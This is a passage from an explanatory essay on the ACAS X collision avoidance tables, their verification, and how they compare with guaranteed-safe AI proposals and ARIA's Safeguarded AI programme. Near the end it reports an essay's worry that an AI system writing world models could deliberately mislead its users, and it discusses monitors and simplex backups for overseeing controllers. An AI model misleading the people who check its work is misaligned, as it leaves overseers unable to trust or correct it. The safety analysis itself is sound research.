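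Damour and colleagues recognised part of this problem in their certification argument, which includes the objection that agreement with standardised data may not be enough. They answered it by comparing the network-based system with the real tables in simulated encounters. Such simulations can reveal behaviour that the box-by-box comparison misses, but they still use the tables as the reference. To find errors in the tables, engineers need an independent standard, such as the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues derived from the aircraft's motion.

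A safety net makes such an error easier to correct once engineers find it. They change the entry in the table and check whether the network agrees with the new advisory at that point. If it doesn't, they add the point to the safety net, without retraining the network or changing its output anywhere else. A major revision might make the safety net too large, and they would then have to train new networks. Training took Christensen and colleagues 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

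## What does ACAS X show about machine-made policies that run with no designer present?

ACAS X shows that people can define a decision problem, have a computer work out the answer to every case, and approve the result for use with no designer present to correct it. People chose the model, the penalties and the tests, and they found the worst faults in the tables by comparing them with something outside the optimisation, so ACAS X doesn't show that a machine could define the problem or judge the result.

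### Unattended operation and unattended development

"No designer in the loop" can mean that a policy runs without its designers, or that nobody oversaw its development. In the second case, no person would have set the policy's goals, reviewed its behaviour or decided that it was good enough to use.

Once a second, ACAS X looks up the costs in its table and selects an advisory, and nobody from Lincoln Laboratory or the FAA can step in if an entry is bad. But the evidence on how it performs comes from simulations and test flights, because airlines have not installed ACAS Xa. In an airliner, a pilot would still fly the manoeuvre unless the autopilot could.

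People were involved throughout the development of ACAS X. Experts chose the penalties and spent years revising them. When an early table alerted too often on parallel approaches, the optimisation did not reveal a fault, because the table was optimal for its model. Analysts noticed the problem because they had recordings of real approaches and an older system to compare the table with. An AI system might be able to make the same comparison, but ACAS X provides no example of this.

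### Comparison with guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in safety-critical roles should come with a quantitative guarantee. One of the co-authors, Clark Barrett, also worked on Reluplex. The guarantee has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
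- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. The ten Reluplex properties cover only that relation, so they do not show that the aircraft avoid each other.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. They do not grade ACAS X, but its parts would fall roughly as follows:

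| Component | Counterpart in ACAS X | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The Markov decision process, which experts wrote and reviewed | 3 out of 5 |
| Safety specification | No near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined by two distances | 3 out of 7 |
| Verifier | Simulated encounters | 2 or 3 out of 10 |
| Verifier | Adaptive stress testing | 4 out of 10 |
| Verifier | The KeYmaera X proofs about safe regions | 9 out of 10 |

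A strong guarantee requires a verifier at Level 8 or above. The simulations used to support the approval of ACAS Xa are well below that level. The KeYmaera X proofs reach it, but they are proofs about the safe regions, not about the table. When the table's advice was compared with those regions, it failed at about 2% of the points.

The cost function is also not a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, but the ACAS X costs define no point at which the system has done enough. The costs weigh collisions against alerts, so the policy with the lowest total cost may allow more collisions than another policy, as von Essen and Giannakopoulou found when they refined the grid. Their suggestion to set maximum rates for NMACs and alerts first, then search for costs that achieve them, is closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

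The European acceptance criteria also resemble a specification. When ACAS Xa failed one of them, the standards groups discussed the failure and accepted it. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide collectively which risks are acceptable, and this was a small example of such a decision, made by experts. But it means the final system met a standard that the groups had relaxed after seeing the results.

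The optimiser and the proofs also use different world models. The proofs' model contains no probabilities and lets the pilot respond in any way that complies with the advisory. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, because a set of possible actions is easier to describe than a person's exact choices. However, the set has to include what people actually do, and the one in the proofs omits the responses of the many pilots who do not comply.

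This mismatch prevents the two parts from forming a single guarantee, but it was useful. Jeannin and colleagues' model did not share the optimiser's assumptions, so it could expose flaws in advisories that the optimiser ranked highest.

The closest match to the whole proposal is Julian and Kochenderfer's work on HCAS, the simplified horizontal system. It includes a model of the aircraft's motion, a requirement that no NMAC occur, and a program that proves the requirement is met. But HCAS is a research system, and the proof covers only one pair of speeds.

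### Arguments about the precedent

As a precedent, ACAS X is best known for its neural networks. *Verification* (Wong, 2022), a set of university course notes, presents ACAS Xu as one of the earliest examples of checking a network for safety properties. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI refer to aviation more generally. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers as a case where engineers have written world models by hand. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, lists passenger aviation among the applications that show the proposal is workable. The record of ACAS X only partly supports this argument.

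The main objection is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that the three-part scheme replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model is accurate enough, and that this effort might be better spent examining the dangers directly.

The essay replies that the model can be inexact as long as it includes everything the real system might do, even if it also includes things the system would never do. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS allows the pilot's acceleration to differ from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². The proof holds as long as real pilots stay within that range. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible.

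The work on HCAS and VCAS contradicts the critic's claim in its general form, because the researchers built such models and proved something useful with them. But the models covered little. The proofs failed under modest departures from the models' assumptions, such as a small position error or a short pilot delay, even though the problem had only two aircraft and a few variables. Some of these failures led the researchers to safer versions of the systems.

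Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for doubts about the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

In a 40-second encounter with one step per second, if the chance of a model error at each step (ε) is 0.001, the safety property holds with probability at least 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. Raising this lower bound to 99.9% would require an ε of about 0.000025. The true probability of safety may be higher, since a model error does not always cause a collision. But in the recordings around Boston, 24% of pilots moved the wrong way, so a model that assumes compliance is far less accurate than either value of ε requires.

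Advocates also propose monitoring the system in use to check whether the world behaves as the model predicts. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks them. The commenter likes the idea but makes the weak objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The compliance check that TCAS lacked at Überlingen is a monitor of this kind.

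Hatfield-Dodds also argues that AI models are far too large to verify, since even a small one has a few billion parameters. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 each, so the proofs about them are little evidence of whether a large model can be verified directly.

But the guarantee does not have to cover the AI system that produced a policy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a policy to be made in any way, as long as the verifier can check the result. ACAS X supports this position, because Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their safe regions without examining the program that computed it. The same check would work if a large language model had written the table.

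A further objection is that verified software cannot compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for making general AI systems safe. Explicit software does compete in collision avoidance, where decision diagrams, for example, reproduce the best advisories in the certified ACAS Xu tables without a neural network. That method does not carry over to a task such as finding a runway in a camera image, because there is no table to reproduce.

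Hatfield-Dodds adds that limiting AI to giving advice is unstable, because a user can connect the advice to a machine that acts on it. In aviation, some Airbus autopilots already fly TCAS advisories themselves, and ACAS Xu can either advise a remote pilot or trigger an automatic response.

According to the essay, the approach suits only some problems. It works best where the science is well understood, and less well where the outcome depends on what particular people do. Collision avoidance has both features, since aircraft motion is easy to model but the largest gaps between the ACAS X models and reality concern the pilots.

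### AI systems that write controllers and proofs

In ACAS X, people wrote the model and the proofs, and a conventional algorithm computed the policy. Researchers now want AI systems to do much more of this work. One large effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of a setting such as a power grid, search for proofs, and train a controller that was easy to verify. One goal was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had proved limits on its probability of failure and outperformed controllers without such proofs. ACAS X has never met this standard, because its performance figures and its proofs concern different things.

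ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was meant to build this controller and moved £18 million to building tools for general AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that these systems were improving so quickly that it made more sense to build better tools for them than to develop specialised systems. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out a revised plan in which many AI agents produce software and other designs together with proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Control systems are a later aim, and possible uses include aircraft flight dynamics and airspace management. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

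The plan relies partly on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. As an invented example, suppose a neural network controls a heater, and x is the difference between the room's temperature and the target. A verifier proves that whenever x is between −5 and 5 degrees, the next value of x is at most 0.8 times as far from zero. This proof about a single step guarantees that a room starting within 5 degrees of the target stays within 5 degrees at every later step, and is within 5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 degrees after ten steps.

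The safe regions for ACAS X work in a similar way. If the intruder starts inside a safe region and the pilot complies with the advisory, the intruder stays inside the region, so nobody has to trace the whole encounter. People spent hundreds of hours finding these regions and proving them safe. Ammann expects AI systems to take over the search and a small, trusted program to check what they find.

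If proofs become easy to produce, the specification and the assumptions will most need human attention, as Ammann also argues. The history of ACAS X supports this, because its best-documented faults came from choices people made about the model or the penalties, such as leaving out parallel approaches. A proof that the table was optimal would have revealed none of these faults.

Even the essay defending guaranteed-safe AI supports unattended development for only parts of the work. It opposes fully automating the world model, because an AI system could introduce mistakes or deliberately mislead its users. If one system wrote the controller, the model and the specification, the same misunderstanding could appear in all three, and the proof would still succeed. ACAS X had some protection against this because separate teams built the table and the safe regions.

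### What made the problem manageable

Several features of collision avoidance made it possible to compute and check ACAS X. Whether a controller designed by an AI system would have the same advantages depends mostly on the controller's task.

A table computed in advance is practical only when a problem has few state variables. The horizontal logic has seven, which require 120 million grid points, and adding three more with ten values each would multiply that by 1,000. A controller for a heater or a pump might need only a few variables, but a household robot that uses cameras would need far too many for a table. An AI system might find a way to split a large problem, as the ACAS X designers did with vertical and horizontal motion, but someone would still have to check the assumptions behind the split.

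The horizontal system chooses among only five advisories, so engineers can compare all of them in any state. Designers can often restrict other controllers in the same way, for example by letting them choose only from a list of approved settings. They can't do this with a system whose purpose is to write text or computer code.

The developers of ACAS X had large collections of radar recordings and TCAS alerts spanning decades. Developers replacing an existing controller may have similar records, but those building one for a new activity will not. Even the developers of ACAS Xu had to rely on models of manned aircraft because there were too few recordings of drones. A new controller can also make old data misleading by changing how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

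ACAS X has an agreed definition of failure, the near mid-air collision (NMAC), which is defined by two distances. A power grid has comparable limits, such as the range of voltages its equipment can tolerate. Harmful advice from a chatbot has no comparable definition, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. Even in ACAS X, the definition covered only part of what the policy had to achieve, and much of the tuning was about which alerts pilots would accept.

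Reviewers had TCAS as a baseline and could reject any table that did worse. An AI-made replacement for an existing controller would have such a baseline too, but a controller for a new task might not. A replacement can also keep the baseline's weaknesses. ACAS Xa kept TCAS's altitude limits, so, like TCAS, it would not have told the jet to climb in the simulated Washington collision.

In ACAS Xa, a pilot carries out the advisory unless an autopilot flies it. An automatic controller would have no pilot in that role. Pilots are a weak check on a bad advisory because they have only seconds to respond and are trained to obey at once, so losing them may matter less than it seems. They also account for much of the uncertainty in the model. Automation removes that uncertainty, but it also removes the chance that a pilot who can see the other aircraft will ignore a bad advisory.

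An AI-made controller for a narrow physical task could therefore have most of these advantages. A general-purpose assistant would have almost none of them.

### The benefits and costs of a frozen policy

The ACAS X table responds to each encounter, but it does not change between encounters. Every unit with the same version contains the same numbers, so a fault in one copy is in every copy. A check of the table remains valid until somebody edits it. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, engineers would have to repeat the checks for every aircraft after every update. Two aircraft that had learned different things might also coordinate badly.

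The disadvantage is that a frozen table cannot adapt to anything its model left out, such as parallel approaches, until somebody replaces it. Replacement is slow, as the revision of the ACAS Xa standard showed. In the meantime, the system cannot detect that its policy is failing. When the drone in Stroeve's simulations kept turning back and forth, nothing in ACAS Xu detected that the drone was making no progress.

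*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for the opposite approach, in which agents keep refining their model of the world while they operate and build a simplified version of it that a program can verify. Such an agent could learn about a situation its designers had missed. However, each change to the model could invalidate earlier proofs, so verification, and in aviation the approval process, would have to keep pace with the learning.

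Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two compromises. Regulators could approve a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Alternatively, a monitor could check for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a simpler backup. A collision avoidance system cannot simply switch off during an encounter, so it would need a backup that can finish the manoeuvre.

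The essay describes a design of this kind, called a black-box simplex architecture. The main controller may do anything that leaves the backup able to recover. The monitor checks only a couple of steps ahead and switches to the backup if recovery would soon become impossible. This limits how far ahead the verifier has to check, even if the main controller is too complicated to analyse.

Jeannin and colleagues' test uses the same principle. It checks whether an advisory is safeable, meaning that it leaves a way to prevent an NMAC later. In a simplex version of ACAS X, the pilot would receive the table's advisory only if it passed this test, and otherwise the system would issue one that did. Jeannin and colleagues made a similar suggestion, to replace unsafe advisories in flight. Such a monitor would depend on its own model. If that model had the intruder flying straight, the monitor could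 still fail when the intruder turned.

### Optimising one number in a trusted rule

Designers can also limit how much of a policy the machine computes. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, start with a simple rule for steering a drone and use dynamic programming to set only one number in it.

For each heading in a set of possible headings, the rule calculates how close the drone and the intruder would come if both flew straight, and it rejects any heading that brings them closer than a chosen distance D. From the rest, it picks the heading nearest to the direction of the drone's destination. If it rejects every heading, it picks the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart.

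Suppose the drone would pass 600 ft from the intruder if it flew straight on, 1,100 ft away if it turned 10 degrees, and 1,700 ft away if it turned 20 degrees. It flies straight on if D is 500 ft, turns 10 degrees if D is 1,000 ft, and turns 20 degrees if D is 1,500 ft.

Because the intruder may turn, a fixed D has to be large to be safe, which causes the drone to make many needless turns. Sunberg and colleagues let the system choose D again at every step, from five values between 500 and 2,000 ft. They computed the policy in advance, with penalties for an NMAC and for leaving the planned path. A full table would have been too large, so they approximated the value of each state with a formula of 1,813 terms. In flight, the system works out which turn each D would produce, estimates the value of the resulting state, and chooses the D with the highest estimate.

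They compared this method with the same rule at a fixed D, and with a policy optimised to choose the turn directly. The table shows how often the drone left its planned path when each system was set to a risk ratio of 5%, scaled so that the directly optimised policy is 100.

| System | Departures from the planned path |
|---|---|
| Turn chosen directly by optimisation | 100 |
| Trusted rule with optimised D | 118 |
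| Trusted rule with fixed D | 131 |

Sunberg and colleagues describe the extra departures as a trade-off for using a rule that people can trust. Optimising D reduced the extra departures from 31% to 18%, and the system made about 10% fewer departures than the fixed rule.

The figures come from a simple test. The drone and the intruder stayed at the same altitude and flew at constant speeds of 30 and 60 m/s, the drone's sensors were perfect, and the simulated intruder turned at random exactly as the optimisation had assumed. The results for fixed and random pilot delays showed that a policy can do much worse when the simulation departs from the model it was optimised for.

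Sunberg and colleagues argue that if regulators trust the rule for every value of D in a range, they should also trust a system that varies D within that range. But a rule that is safe at each fixed value might steer left at one and right at another, so a system that kept changing D could alternate between left and right. Regulators would need evidence that the rule is safe when D changes during an encounter.

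That is still easier to check than a policy that can order any turn at any time. The method could also suit controllers made by AI systems. Engineers would write and verify a simple rule, including what happens when its settings change, and the AI system would choose only the settings. Even a badly chosen setting would then produce behaviour the engineers had already checked.
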